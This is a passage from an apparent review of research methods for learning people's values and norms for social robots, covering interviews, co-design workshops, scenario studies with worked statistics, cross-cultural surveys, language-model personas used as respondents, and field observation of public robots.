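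The residents' reasons matter. One was reluctant to tell the robot where to go, and another did not want to burden it. The second resident may have been treating the robot as considerately as she would a busy nurse, and might be happy to have its company once she learned that it does not get tired. A good interviewer would ask whether she would still prefer to walk alone if it were no trouble to anyone. Without that question, the team could mistake a misunderstanding for a wish for independence and let her take a risk she did not want.

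Personal small talk created a conflict between individuality and privacy. Residents seemed willing to let the robot know about their hobbies and former jobs, and people in all the groups thought that personal conversation would make the walk more pleasant. But all three relatives objected to giving it information about the family. One caregiver said that the robot should not discuss family or health in a corridor, where other people could hear. A bystander suggested that the robot use only what the resident had told it, because it would be unsettling if it already knew where she lived. The researchers recommend that the robot talk about the present, let the resident raise personal subjects, and avoid sensitive ones.

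Confidentiality caused a related problem. Caregivers generally agreed that the robot should keep residents' conversations private, but made an exception for information about their physical and mental condition. A resident who tells the robot she feels low may not expect a nurse to hear of it. Zhong and Schmiedel propose that the robot ask for her consent before sharing it. The interviews mainly show who would lose what under such proposals, and choosing between them is a separate step.

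### Designing with people

In co-design, the people concerned help to invent the robot as well as comment on it. For *Co-designing Accessible Public Robots*, Han, Li and colleagues (2024) first interviewed 15 people with mobility disabilities and eight robotics practitioners. They then held four 90-minute workshops by video call, each pairing one disabled person with one practitioner. Each pair imagined a public robot while a facilitator sketched it. The pair then picked cards describing situations, such as the robot bumping into someone's mobility aid, and worked out how the robot should respond.

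In one workshop, Adrianne, who uses a power wheelchair and has limited use of her hands, wanted a robot to fetch groceries. (The names are pseudonyms.) Michael, who runs a robotics start-up, asked how long her shopping took. With a human assistant, she could collect five items in about 20 minutes. She asked whether a robot could match that, and he admitted it could not. Adrianne said she would not mind if it took three times as long, because she disliked inconveniencing people by asking for help. From her question about speed alone, Michael might have concluded that efficiency mattered most to her and dropped the idea. Her reply showed that she wanted the robot for her autonomy.

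Participants found other problems by sketching. Adrianne pointed out that the base of an existing robot would block the aisle, so the pair built their robot into a shopping trolley. Another pair, designing a snow plough, noticed from the first drawing that people would not see it against the snow, and added stronger colours and lights. The remaining pairs designed a cargo carrier and a guide for crossing the road.

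All four robots were meant to help disabled people, yet in the interviews the same group had worried about competing with robots for space and dropped kerbs. Fourteen of the 15 reacted badly to a picture of several robots on a pavement. The responses differed partly because Han and colleagues asked the workshop pairs to reimagine pavement robots with accessibility at the centre. A company looking for useful products could learn a lot from the workshops, but a city deciding whether to allow delivery robots should pay more attention to the interviews. The practitioners' interests also affected the discussion. One who had studied how close robots should come to people kept returning to how wheelchair users would get around the robots.

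*Value Elicitation for a Socially Assistive Robot Addressing Social Anxiety* (Poprcova, Lefter and colleagues, 2025) describes a shorter workshop on a robot that would let anxious people practise social situations. Eight participants in two groups spent about 70 minutes writing down risks, benefits and design ideas, voting on them and presenting the best. One group focused on giving the robot different personalities and simulating groups of people, while the other wanted the robot to teach specific skills and adapt its exercises to the user.

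The participants were mainly researchers who develop technology for mental healthcare, and the organisers had not recruited them for having social anxiety. Such experts can identify treatments that are unlikely to work, but they cannot stand in for a patient who would be ashamed to be seen with the robot, and they rated shame as a minor risk. Poprcova and colleagues accept that the next step is to involve people with social anxiety.

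The voting was also less precise than the labels of high, medium and low importance suggest. Each person had four marks and could put them all on one idea. The first author then coded the ideas into values, which sometimes softened an objection. For example, "Not a solution" became "practical impact", and a question about whether a robot's feedback was any good became "meaningful feedback" and "acceptance". A designer who sees "acceptance" on a list may try to make the robot more acceptable, although the participant was asking whether it would help at all.

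### Stories and games

Design fiction uses an invented story, advertisement or news report to place people in a future where the robot already exists. It can bring out consequences that take years to appear, which an interview about next month's trial would probably miss. For the therapy robot, a team might write a letter from a daughter who has learned that her mother, two years on, speaks more to the robot than to the nurses. Readers could say what, if anything, has gone wrong and who should have prevented it.

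A story used to open a workshop can also suggest answers to the participants. Poprcova and colleagues began theirs with Tim, a socially anxious PhD student who practises conversations with a robot. In the story, the robot adjusts to his anxiety, he feels safe because it does not judge him, and he worries that people will notice something rehearsed in his manner. The participants later listed an adaptive programme as a design idea, safety as a benefit and acting less naturally as a risk. They may well have thought of these without the story, but we cannot tell from this workshop. A team could give a second group a different story and see which answers come up in both.

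Role-playing games go further by making people act. In *Beyond Value Elicitation*, De Ninno, Inverardi and Belotti (2025) designed a game about digital privacy for ten players aged 21 to 66, in two groups. The players played themselves, while a researcher, as game master, described events and spoke for the other characters. In one of the eight main scenarios, an elderly concierge asked for help setting up an email account and staying safe online. The players had to decide whether to spend time on him, without knowing that he had a useful clue. They kept diaries during the game and afterwards compared their decisions with their lives outside it.

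The game showed people acting against their own principles. One player knew the risks of sharing an email address but did so under pressure from the group, and blamed the others afterwards. Another gave an address away out of curiosity about what would happen next. In an interview, both might have said they guarded their personal data. The second case also shows a weakness of the method, because players want the story to continue and may take risks they would avoid at home.

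De Ninno and colleagues next gave a language model each player's decisions, diary entries and comments, and it wrote a description of how that player dealt with moral choices. The model then used these descriptions to predict the players' answers to ten new yes-or-no questions. It was right 81% of the time when it also had details of the game and instructions based on anthropology. It was right 68% of the time with the game details but not the instructions, and 51% with the players' records alone, about the same as tossing a coin.

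Ten players each answered ten questions, which gave only 100 answers, so the gap between the two better versions was 13 answers. The comparison would also be more informative with a simple rule included, such as always predicting the cautious choice. One player, a former law enforcement officer, had presented himself as an expert but often left difficult decisions to the group. Both of the better versions correctly predicted only six of his ten answers, probably because the game had never tested the expertise he claimed.

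The method would transfer easily to robots, although nobody in this game met one. A game master could play the lunch robot arriving while a resident is arguing with her son, and a player could decide whether to send it away. Unlike a real trial, the game could include a fall or a leaked conversation without hurting anyone.

### The HRI Value Compass

Abbo and colleagues compiled a list of values for robots that forms the basis of the HRI Value Compass, a web tool for researchers in human-robot interaction. They searched four databases for work on social robots published from 2006 to 2023 and narrowed 2,079 records to 43 publications. They copied 235 relevant passages from these publications and coded them into 24 topics under nine values.

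The researchers then presented the list to specialists in the ethics and philosophy of technology. Six agreed to take part, although the reported members of the two focus groups total five. The specialists first looked for values in four short stories about robots, which the researchers had drafted with ChatGPT and edited to remove mentions of moral values, and then criticised the list. Among other changes, dignity replaced honour, and equity, which takes people's circumstances into account, replaced equality. The final version has 26 topics under eight values: agency, connectedness, privacy, autonomy, equity, dignity, virtue and welfare.

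A researcher using the Compass first describes who will use the robot, where, when and why. The tool then goes through the topics with questions and links to publications, and ends with a summary of the answers. Many topics come in opposing pairs. Under connectedness, for instance, one topic is whether the robot provides company and another is whether it replaces human contact. A team excited about its companion robot therefore has to consider both.

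Twenty researchers and students each tried the tool on two of the stories. On a five-point scale, they gave an average of 4.05 to the statement that it helped them find values they would otherwise have missed. They were less sure that they would use it again (2.90), and several found it long or repetitive. Another 26 people signed up but did not finish, and they may have liked it less. Users felt that the tool widened their thinking, but the pilot could not confirm this because it had no comparison group working without the tool.

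Comparing the Compass with the Swiss study shows how a list can also steer a team. The Compass has no topic for calmness or for collaboration between the robot and staff, both of which mattered in the nursing home. It does have topics for emotional attachment and for who is responsible when something goes wrong, which were not on the Swiss cards as such. The two lists also group values differently. On the Swiss cards, autonomy covered making one's own decisions and acting on them. In the Compass, it means freedom of thought, while physical independence comes under agency. A resident's wish to walk back alone would therefore count towards autonomy in the Swiss study and agency in the Compass, so comparing how often each value appears would be misleading.

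The list also reflects its sources, which were 43 publications by researchers in North America and Western Europe. The search excluded transport and service robots. A team designing a delivery robot could still use the question about the consent of bystanders, but would find nothing in the Compass about blocked kerbs. The safest approach is to ask people open questions first, then use the list to look for gaps, and keep a blank card for anything that does not fit.

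### Values inferred from conversation

A language model could in principle work out what people value from how they talk, without asking them about values. In *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) tested how people react to this. For about a month, twenty people in their twenties exchanged news about work, friends and hobbies with a text chatbot called Day. Its instructions told it to behave like a curious friend and did not mention values. The participants also completed the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's standard 57-question survey, which measures 19 values.

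A language model then used the chats to map each person's concerns, and to answer questions and fill in the survey on their behalf. Its survey answers agreed moderately well with the participants' own, but it tended to overestimate how much they valued self-direction and underestimate how much they valued tradition. In a blind comparison of two charts of their values, 15 of the 20 participants preferred the one based on their own answers. Even so, 13 finished the study believing that AI can understand human values.

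In another test, the model wrote answers in each participant's name, and participants rated them without knowing how it had produced them. On a scale from 0% ("not like me at all") to 100% ("very much like me"), answers based on the chats averaged 77%, answers based on the survey 73% and generic answers 51%. A month of conversation, averaging more than three hours per person, therefore did only slightly better than a questionnaire.

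The main limitation is that the model can use only what came up in conversation. One participant pointed out that someone who talks mostly about her job will seem to care mostly about her job. Newer models may draw better conclusions than the one in this study, which used conversations from 2025, but their conclusions about subjects a person avoids will still be guesses, and they would have little evidence about a quiet resident with dementia.

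This study was of a chatbot and gives no direct evidence about robots. But a robot that chats with residents on the way to therapy could collect similar material, including the family details that relatives in the Swiss home wanted to keep from it. Some of Day's users felt exposed when they saw how much it had gathered, and 17 of the 20 worried about companies using such technology. Yun and colleagues warn that a system could use its apparent understanding of people to mislead them. A care home considering the method would need to ask residents first, show them what the model had inferred and let them correct it.

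### How answers mislead

It is easy to mistake how often people mention a value for how important it is to them. In the Swiss study, people mentioned safety more often than autonomy. Zhong and Schmiedel suggest that this is partly because autonomy came up mainly when a resident refused therapy, whereas safety was relevant throughout. Suppose 20 people each mention safety in four tasks and autonomy in one. Safety will get 80 mentions and autonomy 20, even if all 20 people believe that a refusal should always be respected.

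The mix of participants also affects the totals. Caregivers and therapists made up 13 of the 23 people in the study, which helps explain why collaboration, largely a staff concern, came up about as often as privacy. A ranking is suspect if it changes when the team counts each person once or gives each group equal weight. To learn which of two values should take priority, the team has to ask about a case in which people cannot have both.

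People may also say what they think the interviewer wants to hear, which researchers call social desirability bias. Residents who depend on the home have reason to be agreeable about a project it supports, and a contact person at the home recruited the staff and relatives. Zhong and Schmiedel report no check for this bias. Typical signs are praise without examples, agreement with two opposite suggestions, and a different answer once the interviewer puts the recorder away. Asking what happened the last time someone came to the door uninvited is less likely to produce a polite answer than asking whether privacy is important. Watching people also helps, since two of the practitioners Han and colleagues interviewed warned that users do not always act as they say they will.

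Staff can speak for residents even when the residents are present. One of the four people in the residents' focus group was a member of the care staff. The carer may have made the residents more comfortable, but anyone who disliked the way staff entered the rooms would have found it harder to say so. The team should watch for comments about what "they" would want, and for residents who glance at the carer before answering. It should also record who made each remark and whose interests it concerned. If this study had relied on staff and relatives, it would have found general agreement that the robot should try to persuade people to attend therapy.

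Small samples are normal in this kind of research, because each interview takes hours to analyse and the aim is to discover concerns and the reasons for them. Small samples are still likely to miss some concerns. If one resident in ten has a particular worry, there is a 59% chance (0.9⁵) that five residents chosen at random will include nobody who has it. It takes 29 residents to bring that chance below 5%, and those who have the worry must still mention it. Researchers often stop when new interviews add no new themes, a point called saturation. Abbo and colleagues report reaching saturation after their two small groups of specialists, but people with similar training may run out of new ideas long before a more varied group would.

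## Scenario studies

Interviews can reveal that one resident wants the robot to knock and come in while another wants it to wait for permission. They usually involve too few people to show how common each wish is, or which details of the situation would change it. In a scenario study, researchers describe a situation or show it in pictures or on film, vary its details systematically and ask many people to judge what the robot does. Nobody has to build the robot, so a team can compare dozens of behaviours cheaply, including some too dangerous to try, but participants are judging a robot they imagine.

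### Building a scenario study

Suppose the care-home robot comes to tell a resident that lunch is ready and finds her talking to a visitor. The team wants to know whether the robot should interrupt or wait for a pause, and whether the answer depends on where she is. The study has two factors, the robot's behaviour (interrupting or waiting) and the place (the resident's own room or the lounge), each with two levels. The team crosses the factors, combining every level of one with every level of the other, to get four versions of the story. The rest of the text is the same in all four.

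The team assigns 200 people to the versions at random, 50 to each, and asks them to rate the robot's behaviour from 1 (very inappropriate) to 7 (very appropriate). These are invented average ratings:

| | Own room (private) | Lounge (public) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot interrupts | 2.4 | 4.4 | 3.4 |
| Robot waits | 5.8 | 5.4 | 5.6 |
| Average | 4.1 | 4.9 | |

A main effect is the average difference one factor makes across the levels of the other. The main effect of waiting is 5.6 − 3.4 = 2.2 points, and that of being in the lounge is 4.9 − 4.1 = 0.8 points. An interaction occurs when the effect of one factor depends on the other. Waiting adds 3.4 points in the resident's own room but only 1.0 in the lounge, so the interaction is 2.4 points.

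People are more comfortable with a robot that interrupts in the lounge than in the resident's own room, but a robot that waits scores slightly higher in the resident's room. The main effects alone don't show this difference, only greater comfort in the lounge overall. The specification could therefore forbid interruptions in private rooms and allow them in the lounge for urgent messages, although 4.4 is barely above the middle of the scale.

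Interactions are harder to measure than main effects. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1.8, a study of 200 people has a standard error of about 0.25 points for each main effect and 0.51 for the interaction. Halving a standard error takes four times as many people, so the team would need 800 to measure the interaction as precisely as the main effects. With 200, an interaction of 2.4 points would still be obvious, but one of 0.8 could easily be chance.

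Each extra two-level factor doubles the number of versions. If the team also varied the urgency of the message, the resident's hearing and who the visitor was, it would have 32 versions. It is usually better to keep only the factors that could change the robot's design.

The team also has to decide how many versions each person sees. Showing several lets researchers compare each person's ratings with one another, which cancels out personal habits such as rating everything highly. However, participants soon notice which detail keeps changing, whereas those who see only one version cannot easily guess what the researchers are comparing.

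Ratings, choices and reasons provide different information. Ratings can show that people find both options acceptable, or neither. A forced choice shows which option they prefer, but not whether they dislike both. Reasons take longer to analyse, but they can reveal that someone misread the story or was thinking of a danger the team had not considered.

### Choosing between two options

Suppose 100 people choose between a robot that protects residents' privacy by waiting outside their rooms and one that works more efficiently by going straight in, and 70 choose privacy. The Bradley-Terry model is a standard way to turn such choices into a scale. It gives each option a strength, b, and calculates the probability that someone chooses option i over option j as:

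P(i over j) = e^bᵢ / (e^bᵢ + e^bⱼ)

Dividing the probability that people choose option i over option j by the probability of the opposite choice gives e^(bᵢ − bⱼ), where b is an option's strength. The difference in strength is therefore the natural logarithm of the odds. For privacy over efficiency, it is ln(70 ÷ 30), or about 0.85. If the difference were zero, people would choose each option half the time. Only differences matter, so the team can set efficiency at 0 and privacy at 0.85.

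If each of the 100 people chose once, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 0.42 to 1.27, which corresponds to between 60% and 78% of people choosing privacy. A hundred choices by ten people would be less informative, because answers from the same person tend to be similar.

The model is most useful with three or more options, because it then makes predictions the team can check. Suppose people also choose safety over privacy 80 times in 100, or odds of 4 to 1. The odds of choosing safety over efficiency should then be 4 × 2.33, or about 9.3 to 1, so people should choose safety about 90% of the time. If they do so only 75% of the time, a single scale does not describe their choices well. They may, for example, imagine a more serious danger when the alternative is losing privacy.

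A strength of 0.85 could also mean either that everyone would pick privacy seven times in ten or that 70 people in 100 would always pick it and the other 30 never would. In a home divided in the second way, letting each resident choose their own setting would suit people better than any single rule.

### Comparing countries

*Perceptions of Domestic Robots' Normative Behavior Across Cultures* (Li, Milani and colleagues, 2019) lists ten norms for household robots: safety, consideration for feelings, privacy, data security, efficiency, compliance with social rules, obedience to the owner's commands, accommodation of what people do, honesty and loyalty to the owner. Some of these, such as safety and privacy, are values that become norms only when someone attaches them to an action in a particular place. The researchers did this with 15 household scenarios, and in most of them two or three norms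 conflict.

In one scenario, the robot at a dinner overhears that a guest may be allergic to a dish. It can interrupt to tell everyone, tell only its owner, or do nothing. The researchers varied whether the owner or the robot was serving, whether the guests were friends or family, and whether the allergy was slight or severe, which made eight versions. Each participant read all 15 scenarios but only one version of each, and rated each possible action from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). After excluding careless and unfinished responses, the researchers had 301 from the United States and 435 from China.

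| Situation | What the robot does | US average | China average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire or burst pipe while the owner is in the bathroom | Goes straight in | 5.35 | 4.56 |
| | Knocks first | 4.32 | 4.79 |
| Someone asks about an outfit | Answers honestly | 5.40 | 4.69 |
| | Answers tactfully | 3.94 | 5.14 |
| A guest may be allergic | Interrupts to tell everyone | 4.49 | 3.56 |
| | Does nothing | 1.66 | 4.21 |
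| Payment details are missing from a grocery order | Asks the owner | 5.97 | 5.35 |
| | Looks them up in past purchases | 3.72 | 4.47 |

In all four situations, the two averages are closer together in China than in the United States. The Chinese respondents may have had weaker preferences, or they may have used the middle of the scale more. That habit would shrink the gap between two options but not reverse their order, so it cannot alone explain the reversals for the bathroom, the outfit and the allergy. Differences between the samples might explain them. The Americans were about 41 on average and evenly split between men and women, whereas the Chinese respondents were about 31 and nearly two-thirds were women.

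The two groups differed most on the allergy scenario. Both most favoured telling only the owner, but the Chinese respondents were far more willing to let the robot do nothing. Li and colleagues suggest that this is because food allergies are less common in Asia and people take them less seriously. If so, the Chinese respondents may have cared just as much about the guest's safety but thought the guest was in less danger. A developer who programmed robots in China to keep quiet about allergies would then be basing a rule on a gap in medical knowledge. Asking respondents for their reasons could have settled whether this explanation is right.

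National averages can also hide large differences within a country. Chinese respondents wanted the robot to be tactful about an outfit worn by its owner or a friend, but preferred honesty with a stranger. The relationship made no significant difference to the Americans. In the bathroom scenario, people in both countries were more willing to let the robot go straight in during a fire than after a burst pipe.

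A weakness of the survey is that some options included a reason as well as an action. In a corridor scenario, the robot moved aside for someone's safety in one option and to accommodate the person in another, though an engineer would build the same behaviour for both.

More recently, *How Do People Accept Robot in Public Space?* (Zeng, Fechner and colleagues, 2026) examined how people view robots they merely share a space with. The researchers showed 176 people in Germany and 169 in Japan the same picture of a cleaning robot and asked whether they would accept such robots in their city. On a seven-point scale, average acceptance was 5.74 in Germany and 5.44 in Japan, a difference of only about a fifth of a standard deviation (p = 0.045). The researchers compared the countries on 21 measures, so they could expect about one difference that size by chance even if the countries were identical.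 The evidence that the Japanese respondents felt more fear (2.77 against 2.21) is much stronger.

Zeng and colleagues also conclude that different things drive acceptance in Germany and Japan. Social norms mattered directly in both countries, alongside usefulness, interest and anger in Germany and trust, surprise and fear in Japan. But everyone saw the same picture and the researchers varied nothing. They inferred the causes with an algorithm that looks for statistical patterns in answers people gave at the same time. A factorial study could test one of these claims by telling a random half of the people in each country what the robot is useful for, then checking whether acceptance rises more in Germany.

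### How a place brings norms to mind

Before writing scenarios, a team needs to know which norms people associate with a place. In *A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots* (2020), Malle, Rosen and colleagues showed 80 people pictures of settings such as a library, a beach and a restaurant. Each person saw four of the eight settings and had up to 60 seconds per setting to type either what one is supposed to do there or what one is not allowed to do. The researchers took the ten most common answers of each kind for every setting, which gave 80 prescriptions and 80 prohibitions.

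Seventy of the prescriptions (87.5%) appeared for only one setting, compared with 37 of the prohibitions (46%). People's views about what they should do therefore seem to depend heavily on the setting, while more of the prohibitions apply to more than one setting. The settings were very different, though. A bedroom and a lounge in the same care home would probably share many more norms than a library and a beach.

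In a second study, 100 people saw a setting and a series of actions, and judged whether each action was a norm there. Nearly everyone recognised the prescriptions that others had listed for that setting, but they also accepted about half of those listed for other settings. The earlier lists had contained only the norms that came to mind first. A team should therefore follow open questions with a list of candidate answers, as Zhong and Schmiedel did with their value cards. This matters most for learning what a robot must not do, because people listed fewer prohibitions than prescriptions.

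The wording of the question also affects whether people report a preference ("Would you like the robot to wait?") or a norm ("Is the robot supposed to wait?"). In *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*, Malle, Bello and Scheutz (2019) describe the context of a norm as the place, the time, the kind of event, who is present and the role of whoever is acting. Each could be a factor in a scenario. Role calls for caution, because the people in the picture studies were thinking about human roles, such as a waitress, and may expect something else of a robot.

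When a study has too many factors to test every combination, researchers can sample combinations at random. Tjomsland, Kalkan and Gunes (*Mind Your Manners!*, 2020) generated 1,000 pictures of a simulated living room for the MANNERS dataset. They varied the number and position of people, children and animals, which way everyone faced and whether music was playing. Fifteen people judged each scene, rating from 1 to 5 how appropriate different robot actions would be. The 16 actions included vacuuming, carrying food and starting a conversation.

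People considered vacuuming or carrying large objects less appropriate when the robot was very close to someone. They considered starting a conversation more appropriate when the robot was close and facing them. The researchers trained a neural network on 29 features of each scene, and its predictions for new scenes had a typical error of about half a point. But those features did not include what the people were doing together or whether they had asked for help. Someone who has just spilled cereal, for example, may want the robot to vacuum close to them.

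### How a robot should refuse

A robot sometimes has to refuse a command, and scenarios let researchers compare refusals without endangering anyone. Hanson, Briggs and colleagues, in *Stealing Is Wrong... and Too Hard to Pull Off Successfully*, filmed a person telling a small humanoid robot to push, drop or throw a cup onto someone asleep. The cup was empty, full of water or full of hot coffee. Combining the three actions with the three contents gave nine requests, which varied in how difficult they were for the robot and how wrong they were. Each of 97 Americans saw three of the requests. After each one, they watched the robot refuse in four ways, chose the refusal they preferred and explained why.

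| Reason the robot gave for refusing | Times chosen (of 291) |
|---|---|
| It would be wrong | 132 |
| It would be wrong, and the robot might fail | 126 |
| The robot might fail | 13 |
| None | 20 |

About 89% of the choices favoured a refusal that gave the moral reason. Neither the contents of the cup nor the difficulty of the action made a difference. The written explanations help account for the near-even split over whether the robot should also mention its limitations. One person argued that its "ability to throw things should not be the decisive factor". Others wanted to know what the robot could do, or thought hearing about its limits would discourage the person from asking again.

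Participants rated even the request with the empty cup as fairly wrong (4.7 out of 7), so the study is a poor guide to refusing harmless but awkward requests. The researchers had also told participants beforehand which actions were difficult for the robot. A refusal that explains what the robot can't do might be more useful to a care-home visitor who doesn't have that information.

Kuzmenko and Shvai (2025), in *When Robots Say No*, compared people's trust in robots that obey dangerous commands with their trust in robots that refuse. The 54 participants, mostly aged 18 to 24 and living in Ukraine, read ten scenarios, each with a dangerous command, such as an order to lift a crate heavier than the robot's rated load. In each scenario, the robot obeyed, refused while expressing concern, or refused and proposed something safer, such as fetching a trolley. On a seven-point scale, average trust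 was 2.84 when the robot obeyed, 6.11 when it expressed concern and 6.20 when it offered an alternative.

For commands like these, people clearly trusted a robot more if it refused. But all ten commands were risky, so a robot that refused everything would have done equally well. The study also had no version in which the robot simply said no, so we cannot tell whether the concern or the alternative made any difference. A better design would cross risky and harmless commands with obedience, plain refusal and refusal with an explanation.

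### Whether imagined robots mislead

Hypothetical bias is the difference between how people respond to imagined and real situations. Someone reading about the lunch robot does not hear its motor or lose her train of thought when it interrupts, and she will not go hungry if it waits too long. If the lack of these experiences changes people's judgements, even a careful factorial design will give precise results that don't match how people would judge a real robot.

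Several studies found that people react similarly to live robots and to filmed or virtual ones. Mara, Stein and colleagues (2021), in *User Responses to a Humanoid Robot*, randomly assigned 120 people to watch the same conversation between an actor and a robot live, through a virtual reality headset, in 3D or on an ordinary screen. The format affected how immediate the scene felt, but not how eerie or likeable people found the robot or whether they would buy one. Plomin, Schweidler and Oehme (2023), in *Virtual reality check*, had people interact with a museum robot in person, in virtual reality or in a game-like version on a screen, and found no difference in trust or engagement. Woods and colleagues, cited in *Framing Effects on Privacy Concerns about a Home Telepresence Robot* (2019), found strong agreement between reactions to a robot approaching in person and to one on video.

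These results are reassuring, but they don't rule out a difference. With about 30 people per group, Mara and colleagues could reliably detect only fairly large ones. Their participants also watched someone else deal with the robot, which is easier to film than a robot approaching the viewer.

Other studies found differences between seeing a robot in person and on video, particularly where people had to interpret movement or signals. In *Unconscious and Intentional Human Motion Cues for Expressive Robot-Arm Motion Design* (2025), changes to a robot arm's motion affected how lifelike and intelligent people thought it was when they saw it in person, but not on video. Video viewers could still tell from a faster withdrawal that the arm was acting out a particular intention.

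Schreiter, Rüppel and colleagues (2026), in *Legible and Intuitive Multi-modal Robot State and Intent Communication*, tested the same robot signals on 100 people online and 139 visitors to a Munich museum. A wheeled robot indicated, for example, that it was about to turn or that something was blocking its way, using either coloured lights or a small humanoid mounted on top that pointed and spoke. People found the humanoid's signals clearer than the lights. Museum visitors found the signals, especially the lights, harder to understand than online participants did, and were less confident in their answers. A team that relied on the online videos alone would have chosen the same kind of signal but overestimated how well people would understand it.

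Factors besides the robot's physical presence may have contributed to that drop. Online participants could replay the videos, museum visitors watched in groups of 5 to 30, and the two samples came from different places. But people passing a delivery robot on a busy pavement can't replay its signal, so that limitation is part of what the team needs to study.

This evidence supports using film to compare options, but gives less reason to trust the exact ratings. It supports written scenarios much less, because none of these experiments compared text with a live robot. *Comparing the Consistency of User Studies Conducted in Simulations and Laboratory Settings* (2024) describes text as effective for conveying complex situations, and pictures and video as better for showing a robot's appearance and movement. Text may therefore be adequate for asking whether a robot should tell a nurse that a resident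 feels low, but it is a poor way to find out how fast the robot should approach the resident.

Repeating part of the study with a real robot is a sensible precaution. In *Vid2Real HRI*, Hauser, Chan and colleagues (2024) showed 385 people first-person videos of a robot that needed help getting through a door, with four versions of its behaviour. They then tested two of the versions in person with 26 people, and the results agreed with those from the videos. A sample of 26 can confirm only a large difference, but testing two versions live takes far less work than testing them all. In the lunch example, the team could stage the two private-room versions, where it expects the largest difference.

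### Language models as respondents

Researchers can also give a language model a description of a person, known as a persona, and ask it to answer as that person would. This is quick and cheap, and makes it easy to report a large number of respondents who are not real people. In *Robots in the City*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) used this method to study whether robots make streets feel safer. They created 18 images of Seoul, covering every combination of road type (three kinds), time (day or night) and robot (none, a delivery robot or a humanoid). Two models that can read images, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma4-26B, each answered as 500 synthetic personas and picked the safer-looking of two images, while only 25 real people did the same task.

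The headline result, that both models preferred streets without robots, comes from the simulated personas. The human participants chose the street with the delivery robot over the empty one 59% of the time. The sample was so small that the true figure could be close to half, but the participants' answers do not support the models' preference for the empty street.

The Bradley-Terry model offers another check. The first two rows of this table, in which the personas match the 25 people by age group and sex, predict how often each group should prefer the humanoid to the delivery robot:

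| Image chosen as safer | People | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery robot over no robot | 59% | 53% | 48% |
| Humanoid over no robot | 28% | 13% | 37% |
| Humanoid over delivery robot: predicted | 21% | 12% | 39% |
| Humanoid over delivery robot: actual | 24% | 4% | 7% |

The people's choices fit a single scale of perceived safety quite well. Gemma's do not fit at all, because it picked the humanoid over an empty street fairly often but almost never over a delivery robot. Gemma chose the humanoid over the empty street 8% of the time by day and 65% at night, while the people chose it 19% of the time by day and 37% at night. Some people said a robot made a dark street feel safer, but one woman in her twenties said meeting a humanoid at night would be very scary.

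The models' answers were also unstable. When Jang and colleagues repeated the choice between a delivery robot and no robot with the left and right images swapped, Qwen gave the same answer only 52% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. Adding more personas would narrow the margin of error around the models' average but would not bring that average closer to what people think.

Older personas chose the delivery robot less often in both models. This is plausible and could reflect either real differences between generations or a stereotype in the models' training data. The models had been instructed to draw on the persona's age, and none of the 25 people was over 60, the age group that matters most for a care home.

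A model's general statements about people may not match how it behaves when role-playing them. *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?* (Mannekote, Davies and colleagues, 2025) tested this with the Trust Game, in which a player decides how much of $10 to send to someone else. The amount sent triples, and the recipient decides how much to return. The researchers first asked three models how traits such as age and education affect trust. They then had each model play 50 personas and checked whether the amounts those personas sent followed the order implied by the model's earlier answers.

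How well the models' predictions matched their personas' behaviour varied widely from trait to trait. When the question left out the rules of the game, the median rank correlation was 0.80 for two of the models and 0.49 for the third, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. For age, the third model's personas behaved in exactly the opposite order to the one it had predicted. Explaining the game first did not reliably improve the match. So a researcher could ask a model whether older people are more wary of robots, get a sensible answer, and then run a simulation in which the older personas are no more wary than the younger ones.

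Mannekote and colleagues used models that are now old, and Jang and colleagues used fairly small ones with step-by-step reasoning switched off, so the best current models may well be more consistent. But a consistent model can still be wrong about the residents of a particular home, and the team can find that out only by asking them. Simulated respondents are more useful for trying out a questionnaire, for instance to find ambiguous wording or decide which versions to show people. Mistakes at that stage matter less because the final answers still come from people.

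## Watching people around working robots

Field observation, in which researchers watch people around a robot that is already at work, can pick up the small adjustments people make for it. These are similar to what happens when two people meet on a narrow pavement and one usually slows down or turns a shoulder. People barely notice these adjustments, so they can't report them in an interview, and a researcher writing scenarios may not think to include them.

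In an early example from San José, the students who ran the street survey for *Robots Among Us* also watched delivery robots for 12 hours. The robots stopped and started seemingly at random, and people usually walked around them or changed direction. Robots went around people much less often. In nine of those hours, the robots got stuck nine times and tipped over three times. Bystanders rescued them every time, but a customer waiting for her meal would not have known about this help.

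Researchers use four main procedures, often in combination:

| Procedure | What it can establish | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Video analysis of short encounters | Who moved first and how the other responded | People's reasons, and how common the encounter is |
| Walking alongside the robot | How encounters vary with the street and the time of day | Split-second movements, and people who avoid the route |
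| On-the-spot interviews | What someone meant by something they just did | People who hurry away or refuse to talk |
| Operators' logs | How often and where the robot stopped, over many trips | Anything the sensors did not detect |

### Encounters on film

For *Walking with Robots*, Brown, Pelikan and Broth (2026) filmed two commercial floor-cleaning robots at a large European airport. They collected six hours of video, divided it among themselves and watched all of it. They picked out 40 encounters that had gone wrong, gone unusually smoothly, or seemed especially typical or strange. After discussing these, they transcribed 22 shorter clips, each between ten seconds and a minute long, movement by movement.

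In one clip, a robot stops directly in front of a couple and a mother with her child. If it had kept going, it would probably have been out of their way before they reached it. They stop too, and for a few seconds nobody moves. Then they walk around it, some to the left and some to the right, and the robot sets off into the path the mother has just chosen. She has to pull her child almost into a run to get past. Brown and colleagues call this the halting problem, because people cannot tell whether a stopped robot is giving way or stuck. The film shows that the trouble came from when the robot started moving again, a detail that an observer taking notes might have missed.

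Another clip shows a robot heading for the gap between the first and second people in a café queue. They make room, it stops, and one of them makes more room. The robot then turns and goes around the queue, so a third person has to move too. Outside some toilets, a robot came between waiting passengers and their bags, then stopped in front of the door. All these encounters would count as successes if the only measure were the number of collisions.

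Brown and colleagues chose clips that showed problems clearly and did not set out to evaluate the robots, so an airport cannot use their study to estimate how often such problems occur. They interviewed staff but not passengers. They describe small frustrations accumulating, but the passengers in the clips mostly stare, and some look amused.

The choice of what to film also matters. Reeves writes in *Understanding Robot Autonomy in Public* that earlier work tended to focus on dramatic moments, such as people helping robots in the snow or vandalising them. He and his colleagues studied ordinary encounters instead, and concluded in *Encountering Autonomous Robots on Public Streets* (Pelikan, Reeves and Cantarutti, 2024) that delivery robots are "granted passage" by people on the street, who work to accommodate them.

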